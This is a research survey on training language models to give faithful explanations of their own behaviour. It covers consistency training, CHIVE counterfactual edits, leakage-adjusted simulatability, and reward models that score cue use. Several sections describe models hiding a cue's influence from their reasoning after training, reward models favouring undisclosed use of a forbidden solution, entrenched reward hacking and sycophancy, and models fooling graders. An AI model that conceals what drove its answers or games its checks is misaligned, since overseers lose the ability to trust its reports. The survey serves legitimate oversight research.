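*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two directions should help each other, because better-behaved models are easier to explain and models that explain themselves are easier to control. The Llama results only partly support this. Behavior training made the model easier to predict, but the model's explanations didn't help predict its behavior. Mixed training was a compromise, with a lower NSG than explanation training and more compliance with harmful requests than behavior training.

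### Vacuous agreement

A model can be perfectly consistent without being useful or informative. If it refuses every request and says that it does, its explanation is accurate but the model is useless. If it claims only to "be safe", its explanation fits almost any response when "safe" is read loosely. In early versions of the refusal experiment, the models often gave the same general principle for every category.

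The researchers took several measures against this:

- **Blanket refusal.** They added a second reward during behavior training and mixed training, with a weight of 0.4, for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for a refusal. They also continued to train the model on ordinary instructions.
- **Vague rules.** They replaced overlapping principles with broader, separate categories, asked for specific criteria, and used the jury so that one judge's reading of a phrase like "be safe" couldn't settle the score.

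However, the jury checks only whether a response is compatible with the rule, which the researchers consider the biggest limitation of their set-up. In the coin experiment, a model that states a probability of 0.5 for every coin loses points on all the biased ones. A rule against explosives recipes isn't penalized in this way, since a model obeys it whether it helps with the personal statements or refuses. The researchers tried asking jurors how likely each response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to train on.

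The paper's examples show the effect. After mixed training, the model refused to screen the personal statements. Its rule forbade graphic violence and sexual content but allowed neutral or critical responses. A reader of that rule would expect the model to help, yet all eight jurors approved it. In another case, a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's product priorities. The explanation-trained model wrote the policy, and its rule was about credit card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm. All eight jurors approved this rule too, although they had instructions to reject rules on a different topic from the request. The NSG test is a better guide to rule quality because Gemini has to predict what the model will do.

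### Why Qwen3-8B learned little

With Qwen3-8B, the jury's scores also improved, but explanation training barely helped Gemini predict the model's responses. The cause was the training data, because Qwen complied with most of the requests from the start and the jurors agreed almost unanimously that its responses followed its rules. Precise and vague rules therefore earned nearly the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

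Training data can show which requests a model accepts and which it refuses only if it contains examples of both. Qwen's responses showed that its rules had to permit compliance but gave almost no information about what they should forbid. When tested on new requests, Qwen nearly always complied with those its rule permitted, but often failed to refuse those its rule prohibited. Behavior training and mixed training did reduce harmful compliance on HarmBench. The researchers recommend adding borderline requests that a model sometimes refuses, but they didn't try this with Qwen.

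The same problem could affect any rare behavior. Explanation training can only reward a model for describing what it does in the sampled responses. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, the misbehavior probably won't appear in the responses to a few hundred training requests, and the model could get a perfect score for a rule that leaves it out.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

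Two years earlier, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) had used behavior training to counter cues. Its method, BCT, teaches a model to answer as if the cue were absent.

1. The model reasons about a question that contains no cue and answers it.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
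3. They fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning and answer in response to the question with the cue.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 reasons that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants and chooses A. When given a cue that favors B, it argues that oil can break down and increase the nutrients, and chooses B. Neither chain of thought mentions the cue, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a problem. After successful training, the model would give the first argument in both cases.

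The method doesn't require correct answers, because the model supplies its own targets. The cues point to a random option, which is sometimes the right one, so that the model learns to ignore them instead of avoiding whatever they suggest. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples with one type of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions. They measured biased reasoning as follows:

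biased reasoning rate = share choosing the suggested wrong answer with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

For two of the cues, asking "Are you sure?" and changing the order of the options, the measure was instead how often the model changed its answer. The control model in the table had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without cues.

| Biased reasoning rate, in percent | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
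|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

On new datasets, BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86 percent. It also reduced the effect of the untrained cues by 37 percent on average, compared with 12 percent for the control model. BCT did little to reduce the influence of arguments for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies their faulty steps. It had no clear effect on the influence of option order, which involves no added text for the model to ignore.

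The most deceptive chains of thought, those that were swayed by a cue but were logically coherent and supported the answer, also became less common. On MMLU, they fell from 27.2 to 15.1 percent of all the chains of thought that Chua and colleagues checked.

The side effects were small in most tests. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, about the same as for the control model. However, accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent. The model's answers varied as much as the control model's when GPT-4 reworded the questions, so learning to ignore opinions did not make it more consistent in general.

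Chua and colleagues count the reduction in biased reasoning as an improvement in faithfulness. This makes sense under the simulatability definition, because the model's reasoning on the plain question now better predicts its answer when a user expresses an opinion. But BCT does not teach the model to recognize or report a cue that still sways it. Hase and Potts's method trains a model to report the cue's influence, but largely leaves that influence in place.

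### When behavior training passes for honesty

The responses BCT trains on never mention the cue, even though it is in the prompt. The model may therefore learn both to follow cues less often and to leave them out of its explanations. In the original experiment, when GPT-3.5 gave a suggested answer, it mentioned the suggestion only 4 percent of the time before BCT and never afterward.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They used BCT to train both models on cues that give arguments for a wrong answer, then looked at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. On these questions, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, both for the trained cue and on average for five untrained ones. Control models trained without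 cues showed no such drop.

Some of these switches happen by chance, so the model has no influence to report. If BCT removes many of the switches that cues actually cause, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and the model could mention cues less often without concealing anything. But this explanation doesn't fit the results for gpt-oss-20b, which mentioned untrained cues less often even though BCT had not significantly reduced their average influence. Someone monitoring this model's reasoning would see fewer signs of that influence while it was still there.

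As an alternative, Imran and colleagues propose rewarding only the final answers. Their method, rate matching, samples 128 responses to a question with the cue and 128 without it. Let *p* be the share that give the suggested answer with the cue, and *q* the share that give it without the cue. Each response to the question with the cue then earns:

reward = −(*p* − *q*) × (*T* − *p*)

*T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. With *p* = 0.40 and *q* = 0.05, the reward is −0.21 for a response that follows the cue and +0.14 for one that doesn't. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

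Rate matching reduced the influence of untrained cues about as much as BCT did for Llama, and more than BCT did for gpt-oss-20b. Neither model mentioned any of these cues significantly less often. But gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that a model will keep mentioning a cue as often. Rate matching worked with only 64 training questions, but it needs far more compute per question.

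Self-CTRL's behavior training has a related weakness. A model that learns to follow its stated rules will look honest in a test that compares rules with responses, but the training doesn't teach it to notice when its behavior departs from them. If later training changes how the model responds, it may keep stating an old rule that is no longer true. The rule also doesn't describe how the model behaved before this training, which matters to someone who wants to know why it recommended rejecting an applicant last month.

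Changing the behavior can still be the right choice when the stated standard is good, as with the hiring model that claims to disregard gender. BCT instead takes as its standard whatever the model does without the cue, which may be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT reduced reward hacking in 95 percent of runs, by an average of 48.5 percentage points. But it reduced sycophancy in only 35 percent of runs, and sycophancy rose by 10 points on average, though there were too few runs to establish a direction. These models were already sycophantic on many questions without a cue, so BCT could use sycophantic answers as its targets.

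### Strategies that are hard to put into words

Behavior training may also discourage a model from behavior it can't easily explain. Suppose a model detects fraudulent loan applications by combining dozens of weak signs. If training rewards it for following a rule of two or three sentences, it can score better by relying on only the signs named in the rule, even if it then misses more fraud. *Self-CTRL* acknowledges this risk and reports that the loss of performance was limited in its experiments. But those experiments trained the model on refusals and measured its general ability with exam questions, so they did not test a task where the best strategy is hard to describe.

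Pres and colleagues say it is still unclear when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. They argue that some loss of accuracy could be worth accepting in high-stakes uses, where people can't trust a system they don't understand. Explanation training avoids that loss if the behavior stays fixed, but a two- or three-sentence rule would then have to leave out most of what the fraud detector does.

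## Training on causes found in real conversations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what might influence a model, such as a professor's opinion or an odd adverb, and the model only had to report whether it did. Someone who asks why a chatbot made a mistake usually has no particular cause in mind. Success with planted cues also may not predict success at this harder task, since Hase and Potts's method gained about 35 points with cues but only about 2 with more general changes to a question. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore built training data from causes that nobody had planted.

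Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches a model's replies to real users for odd behavior, then edits the prompts until it finds what the behavior depends on. Most random edits would change nothing or change the answer for an obvious reason, so another language model chooses the edits and runs the experiments.

### From an odd answer to its cause

In one case, a user wanted an explanation of an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B incorrectly wrote that it returns numbers from 2 to 9. CHIVE found the cause in four steps.

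1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, in this case whether the response treats max as the top of the range. Another model applies that question to every response from then on. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses.
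3. **Investigate.** Opus edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It runs between 5 and 15 such experiments. When it renamed max and min to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers drop the investigations with low scores.

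The explanation was that the names max and min made Gemma expect a range with those limits, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly.

The experiments also yield counterfactual claims that a particular edit would raise or lower the behavior's frequency by 30 percentage points or more. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims with changes in between because chance could easily decide those labels. Here is how these thresholds apply to some of the edits in the randomNum case.

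| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename both parameters to a and b | 3% | True |
| Rename only max | 17% | True |
| Rename only min | 7% | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | Left out |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

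Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false claims look plausible because they concern edits that Opus considered promising enough to test.

The claims are more trustworthy than the explanations. For example, in the report on randomNum, the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful is listed as refuted, even though asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured outcomes as test labels.

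Each investigation cost an average of $1.90 in Opus fees for test data and $0.90 for training data, which used fewer experiments and 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. The 28,330 investigations that supplied Qwen3-8B's training data cost about $26,000, not counting the computing needed to run Qwen.

CHIVE can also expose a misleading chain of thought. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when Opus moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

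### Predicting whether an edit matters

Even strong models can be bad at predicting how an edit to a prompt will affect their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When asked beforehand, both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said the addition would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

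Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on this kind of question. They showed the model one claim about its original response, and it had to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model to produce its training data, so that model's gains might partly reflect Opus's skill at choosing what to test. The larger model investigated itself, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

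The researchers then tested both models on new claims from WildChat and from a different source, PETRI, a tool in which one model plays the user and steers another through situations that might provoke bad behavior. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and judged the same claims. The score was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

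Both models improved substantially on both sources and finished within 0.03 of Opus. On WildChat, the smaller model scored 0.001 below Opus and the larger one scored 0.013 above it. Either difference could be due to chance.

The test claims had passed several filters, including one that removed behavior with no clear mechanism, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. Without the filters, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. The advantage came mostly from the cases with no clear mechanism, where there is no answer to be found by general reasoning and having learned a particular model's habits helps.

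The researchers also tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Some were user opinions about moral conflicts, and others were cues on MMLU exam questions, like those Hase and Potts used. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. Each test had equal numbers of hints that did and didn't matter, so accuracy follows from two rates in the paper:

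accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

After training, Qwen3-8B had a true positive rate (recall) of 82 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent on user opinions, so its accuracy was (0.82 + 0.91) / 2, or about 87 percent.

| Accuracy on hints, in percent | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user opinions | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50 | 65 | 83 |
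| Qwen3.5-397B, user opinions | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Accuracy rose in all four tests, but only Qwen3-8B beat Opus, and only on user opinions. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that the hint mattered, while the larger model almost always answered that it didn't. Even after training, the larger model recognized only 11 percent of the opinions that had changed its answer. Its AUROC was better than its accuracy suggests, because it ranked the cases fairly well even though it didn't often answer yes.

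A model could have achieved some of Cheah and colleagues' results by reporting an opinion's influence whenever the opinion matched the answer. These tests rule out that shortcut, which would score 50 percent because the answer matches the hint in every test case. The exam questions offer another shortcut to a model that knows the subject. Some hints point to the correct option, so an answer that would have stayed the same without the hint is more likely to be correct. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped Opus.

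They know of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to an entirely new setting. The format was less new, because the hint questions used the same claim template as the training data. But the training behaviors ranged from coding errors to odd plot choices, so the transfer to planted hints is broader than transfer from one cue to another in earlier experiments.

### Why free-text explanations did worse

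A yes-or-no question helps only if someone has already thought of the right edit, so it would be more useful if the model could name the cause itself. The researchers therefore trained other copies of the two models to answer "why did you do that?" with the report from each investigation. These reports list the likely causes, the experiments that support each one, and the hypotheses that failed.

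The researchers tested these models on hints by asking them why they had given an answer. A judge model then checked whether each explanation attributed the answer to the hint. An explanation was correct if it did this when the hint had changed the answer, or did not when the hint had made no difference. Accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent for the larger model but did not improve for the smaller one. Opus scored 64 percent.

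Nearly all of the larger model's gain came on the user-opinion test, where its accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent. On exam questions, its accuracy rose only from about 68 to 71 percent, while Opus reached about 78 percent. Opus's overall score was low because it attributed every answer in the opinion test to the user's opinion.

Qwen3-8B learned to cite the user's opinion as a reason for its moral judgments, but not to distinguish when the opinion had mattered. Before training, it almost never gave this explanation. Afterward, it gave it in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82 percent of cases where it hadn't. Counting only how often the model gave this explanation would make the training look like a great improvement.

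The wording of the question also matters. When Opus was asked to explain the larger model's moral judgments, it always cited the user's opinion. When it was asked to predict whether removing the opinion would change those judgments, it said yes for only 32 percent of the influential opinions and 3 percent of the others. A "why" question can be answered by listing anything that could have played a part, while answering the yes-or-no question requires judging whether one factor was decisive.

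For the investigations held out from training, five simulators predicted the effects of edits with and without the model's explanation. The untrained models' explanations didn't help. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues say that the trained models confidently claimed that specific edits would change their behavior, and were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the transcript, and these explanations sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction. The weak simulators had fewer correct predictions to abandon.

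The training text is one likely reason for the false confidence. The report for randomNum states that the answer is correct about 97 percent of the time with neutral parameter names, which Opus found by running the experiment. A model trained to write such reports has run no experiments, so it has to guess the results and state them as findings. A yes-or-no answer avoids this problem because the probability the model assigns to "yes" can reflect its uncertainty.

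Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped simulators for all 18 untrained models they tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. The earlier models explained decisions about short records that had a fixed set of features, while CHIVE selects for unusual behavior and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

They also give reasons why both tests might understate what the models had learned:

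- The training conversations are long and contain several plausible causes, while the hint questions are short and contain one obvious cue.
- An explanation can be largely right without settling what a particular edit would do.
- Weak simulators may fail to make use of a good explanation, and strong ones need a very good explanation to improve at all.

In a further test, the researchers kept only investigations with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. All the trained models improved, but the same pipeline had produced both the training data and the correct answers, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence.

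### No sign of privileged access

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues compared self-trained and cross-trained models, as in *Looking Inward*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with the same number of claims about Llama. The cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one in both cases.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found a self-trained advantage on hints with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general tendencies, which would take more data when the behaviors are this varied.

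Another possible reason is that a model can find out what it would answer without the hint just by answering the question. CHIVE instead has the model predict how often a behavior would occur across many long responses to an edited prompt, which is hard to work out in a one-word reply.

Zeng and colleagues, who like Karvonen worked in Anthropic's fellowship program, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They had a language model write edits for questions from about 100 datasets, then used reinforcement learning to train models from three open families to predict their own behavior. The models improved, and some of the gains carried over to new tasks, but models had no consistent advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior.

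One later experiment suggests the opposite. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. On five tests, including ones for flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

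The gap is weaker evidence of privileged access than its size suggests. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with an outside model as the target, so they can't rule out that the two trained outside models learned the task badly. An untrained outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, and the untrained Qwen scored 0.793 the same way, both higher than the trained outside models.

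The 0.907 also appears to come from the first stage of training, which used no CHIVE data. The second stage used reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason before answering, partly on 4,520 questions from the CHIVE pipeline. This raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, compared with 0.822 for GLM-5.3 with reasoning.

### Did the behavior stay the same?

Karvonen and colleagues took their test labels from the original models, so a change in behavior during training could not have raised the scores. The gains in prediction must therefore come from the models' descriptions of themselves. But those predictions describe the original model, and the trained one may behave differently.

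In a side experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits while penalizing changes in its ordinary replies. The penalty used the same measure of divergence as Guo and colleagues' and applied to only 1 percent of the training examples. With the penalty, Qwen's behavior barely changed. The remaining divergence was 0.03, comparable to the effect of storing a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. The penalty also preserved Qwen's ability to reason at length before answering, which training without the penalty had damaged.

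The penalty did not improve the predictions. This would make sense if Qwen relied on learned facts about the original model, because those facts stay equally accurate however much Qwen changes. If its predictions were based on its own current workings, they should match the old labels less well as it changed.

The penalty is still useful in practice because developers could add this training last, without changing how the released model behaves or having to measure its behavior again.

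The observer experiment used a different safeguard, repeatedly training the assistant to stay close to the original model's outputs, but the assistant's behavior still shifted. Other ways of monitoring it also became more accurate on average, and the score for simply asking the assistant rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers could not determine whether the assistant's misbehavior had become easier to spot or the observer's skill had carried over to the assistant.

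### The value of a self-report that outsiders can match

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions are not useful in themselves, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They defend the task as practice for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

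This defense depends on the skill carrying over to those questions, and it may not. Karvonen and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that the behaviors CHIVE finds are mostly fairly simple. Developers worry about more complex cases, such as a model writing code to fool its grader. If the trained models mainly learned patterns from behavior that researchers could check, those patterns may not hold where nobody can check. Researchers could also read a model's internal activity in such cases, but none of the three tools for this that Karvonen and colleagues tested helped Opus predict the effects of edits better than the transcript alone did.

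Predictions could still save work during an investigation, because proposing causes is often easier than choosing between them. The researchers gave older versions of Opus descriptions of four known cases of odd behavior and asked for five possible causes of each. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time in every case. A trained model could rank such guesses so that an investigator tests the most promising edits first. The ranking would take little compute, because Qwen3-8B is far smaller than Opus and did about as well on the WildChat claims.

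A different model could do the ranking just as well, though. In *Strangers to Themselves*, an outside model that had read a record of another model's past behavior predicted that model's new behavior better than the model itself did from the same record. The average correlations were 0.28 for the outside model and 0.19 for the model itself. An auditor can also train and use a separate predictor without changing the audited model or relying on its honesty.

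Self-reports are easier to justify for the most capable models, since there may be no stronger outside investigator to study them. Qwen3.5-397B's training shows that a model can investigate itself and learn from the results. But the model learned to predict the effects of edits much more reliably than to name causes, so someone still has to suggest what to test.

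## When training rewards explanations that sound right

The methods described so far compare a model's explanation with what the model does, but much of the training that shapes a chatbot before its release does not. Developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score well. Because the reward model's only input is text, its score can reflect whether a reason suits the answer, but not whether that reason played any part in how the chatbot chose the answer. This training therefore favors an invented reason over the real one when the invented one sounds better.

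### Explanations that give away the answer

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a score that rewards helpful explanations can also go wrong. The study used T5, a small language model from Google, with a second copy of T5 as the simulator. The simulator had to predict the first model's answer to the original question, not to a changed one. An explanation can make this easy by restating the answer. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A simulator can pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning anything about how the model decided.

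The researchers call this leakage. They couldn't discard every leaking explanation, because good explanations often leak too. They estimated that about 85 percent of human-written explanations leaked the answer on common-sense questions, and about 97 percent on SNLI.

Their solution, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), first checks whether the simulator can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS then measures how much the explanations help in each group and averages the two results:

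gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question only

LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | 20 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

The simulator's overall accuracy rises from 72 to 86 percent, but LAS is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points, because explanations that don't give away the answer lower the simulator's accuracy by 10 points. LAS weights the two groups equally, whatever their size. When nearly all explanations leak the answer, half of the score depends on a few cases, so the score can be imprecise.

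The adjustment made a large difference on the common-sense questions. The simulator predicted 92.3 percent of answers with explanations from one of the T5 models and 90.1 percent with people's explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for people's.

Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, although leaking explanations scored only slightly higher than others (3.21 versus 3.02 on SNLI). A reward based on such ratings would therefore slightly favor explanations that leak the answer.

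The researchers then trained the explanations directly, with this reward:

reward = α × p(answer given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer given explanation only)

The probabilities come from the simulator, and α sets how heavily the reward penalizes leakage. This was explanation training, since the reward did not push the model's answers toward the simulator's predictions. One of the two training algorithms, reinforcement learning, was unstable. The other reduced leakage in one case from 85.6 to 75.2 percent, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant. In that case, LAS rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so the explanations still made the simulator less accurate on balance.

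Later tests with counterfactual questions largely avoid the problem. In Mayne and colleagues' test, for instance, the simulator already has the model's original answer, so an explanation does not score higher for repeating it.

### Rewarding a good argument for the correct answer

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MARIO, a method meant to help small models write better rationales, which are explanations that come before the answer. MARIO first trains a T5 model with 0.7 billion parameters on rationales from GPT-3. It then rewards the model for answering correctly and for writing rationales that make sense, avoid repetition and support the correct answer.

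The reward for supporting the correct answer comes from two judge models, one that reads the rationale and one that doesn't:

consistency = p(correct answer given question and rationale) − p(correct answer given question only)

The formula resembles a simulatability gain, but it uses the correct answer instead of the model's own. In one of the paper's questions, a bread knife cuts bread smoothly and cake roughly, and the model must choose which has less resistance. The correct answer is bread. The table shows the rewards that three rationales could receive, with invented probabilities and a starting probability of 0.60 for "bread".

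| Rationale | What moved the model | Probability of "bread" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things with less resistance are easier to cut, and the bread has the smooth cut. | The words "bread knife" | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| The question mentions a bread knife, so I choose bread. | The words "bread knife" | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Cake is softer, so it has less resistance. | The softness of cake | 0.30 | −0.30 |

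The first rationale receives the highest reward, although the model in this example never considered how smooth the cuts were. The second discloses what influenced the model and receives less. The third accurately describes how a model arrived at "cake", but it loses reward because it supports the wrong answer. Cheah and colleagues criticize MARIO on these grounds, arguing that its reward favors persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

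MARIO improved the qualities it rewarded. Ramnath and colleagues showed people a question, its correct answer, and two rationales, one from MARIO and one from a model that had only been fine-tuned on GPT-3's rationales. Most raters preferred only MARIO's rationale on 67 to 83 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. On StrategyQA, accuracy also rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the rationales described the model's own decisions, and raters couldn't judge this from the correct answer and two arguments for it, so we don't know whether faithfulness rose or fell.

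The researchers also found that a weak reward can produce text that doesn't even sound good. When they rewarded T5 for factual accuracy, as scored by a larger language model, it answered a question about whether snow leopards can swim by writing twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a reward for varied wording stopped the repetition, but the model then wrote incomplete rationales.

### When admitting a cue costs reward

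In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether ordinary reward models encourage misleading explanations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a useful cue, told it not to use the cue, and checked whether it did anyway.

In the first setting, the model solves a math problem with a "math book" in the prompt that contains the solution to that problem. The prompt forbids using the book's solutions. In one problem, a doctor gives Roy five tablets and tells him to take one every 15 minutes, and the question is how long they will last. He takes the first tablet immediately, so the answer is 60 minutes. When the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, Llama multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75. With the correct solution in the prompt, it answered 60 and listed the times as the solution did, but never mentioned the book.

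In the second setting, the model chooses a pronoun for a sentence about someone in a particular occupation, with instructions not to rely on gender stereotypes. In one sentence, a dental assistant tells a patient that the procedure will start soon. Llama wrote that it would make no assumptions about the assistant's gender, then chose "she", giving as its reason that explaining is typically associated with female speakers. When "person" replaced "dental assistant", it chose "he".

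To test how a reward model scores such responses, the researchers had a larger Llama model write three responses to each of 200 math problems. One was wrong, one was correct and admitted using the book, and one was correct but didn't admit it. They scored these with a publicly available 27-billion-parameter reward model. Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones on average, but correct responses that admitted using the book scored lower than those that didn't. A model can therefore get the highest reward by using the book's solution without admitting it.

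The researchers then used reward models to steer Llama in two ways. The simpler one, best-of-N, samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. The table shows the effect of choosing the best of 16 responses with the 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| Percent | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct math answers | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Admits using the math book | 2.7 | 1.7 |
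| Stereotypical pronouns | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| Admits using a stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 |

Some of the improvement on the math problems is legitimate, because choosing among 16 responses raised accuracy to 78.6 percent even without the solution. The pronoun results show the problem more clearly. Without the occupation, the best of 16 responses was stereotypical only 51.5 percent of the time, close to chance, so the reward model was favoring stereotypes that the occupation had prompted. Admissions also rose, but by less than half as much as stereotypical responses.

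The second way was to train Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the highest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. This is closer to how developers train chatbots. The researchers combined it with giving the reward model information about how Llama had reached its answers.

### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

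Ferreira and colleagues reran each prompt without the cue. If the answer changed, they took this as evidence of the cue's influence and added a sentence to the response before the reward model scored it. For the math problems, they added an admission that the model had used the solutions. The reward model could then penalize a violation that it couldn't have detected from the original text.

They tried two rules for adding this warning. The first adds it whenever removing the cue changes the answer. The second adds it only when the answer is correct or stereotypical with the cue but not without it. The second rule is more precise, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favors.

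The table shows how often Llama gave misleading explanations before and after DPO. An explanation counts as misleading if the answer is correct or stereotypical only when the cue is present, and the explanation doesn't acknowledge the cue. "Single" is Llama's response when it always picks the most probable next word, and "majority" is the most common answer among 16 samples.

| Misleading explanations, in percent | Math, single | Math, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
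|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B, warning after any change | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 8B, warning by the second rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B, warning after any change | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 27B, warning by the second rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

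Training with ordinary reward models made misleading explanations more common in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions were for pronouns with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends on which violations the reward model penalizes. The warnings brought the rate for pronouns below its starting level in every case, but they helped much less with the math problems. Even with the second rule, majority answers had more misleading explanations than before training.

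The warnings work mainly by changing behavior. The researchers add the warning whether or not the explanation already admits the cue, so the reward model can penalize using the cue but doesn't reward admitting it. With best-of-16 selection and the second rule, the system relied less on the occupation, and stereotypical pronouns fell from 72.4 to 57.5 percent, but admissions stayed at about 30 percent.

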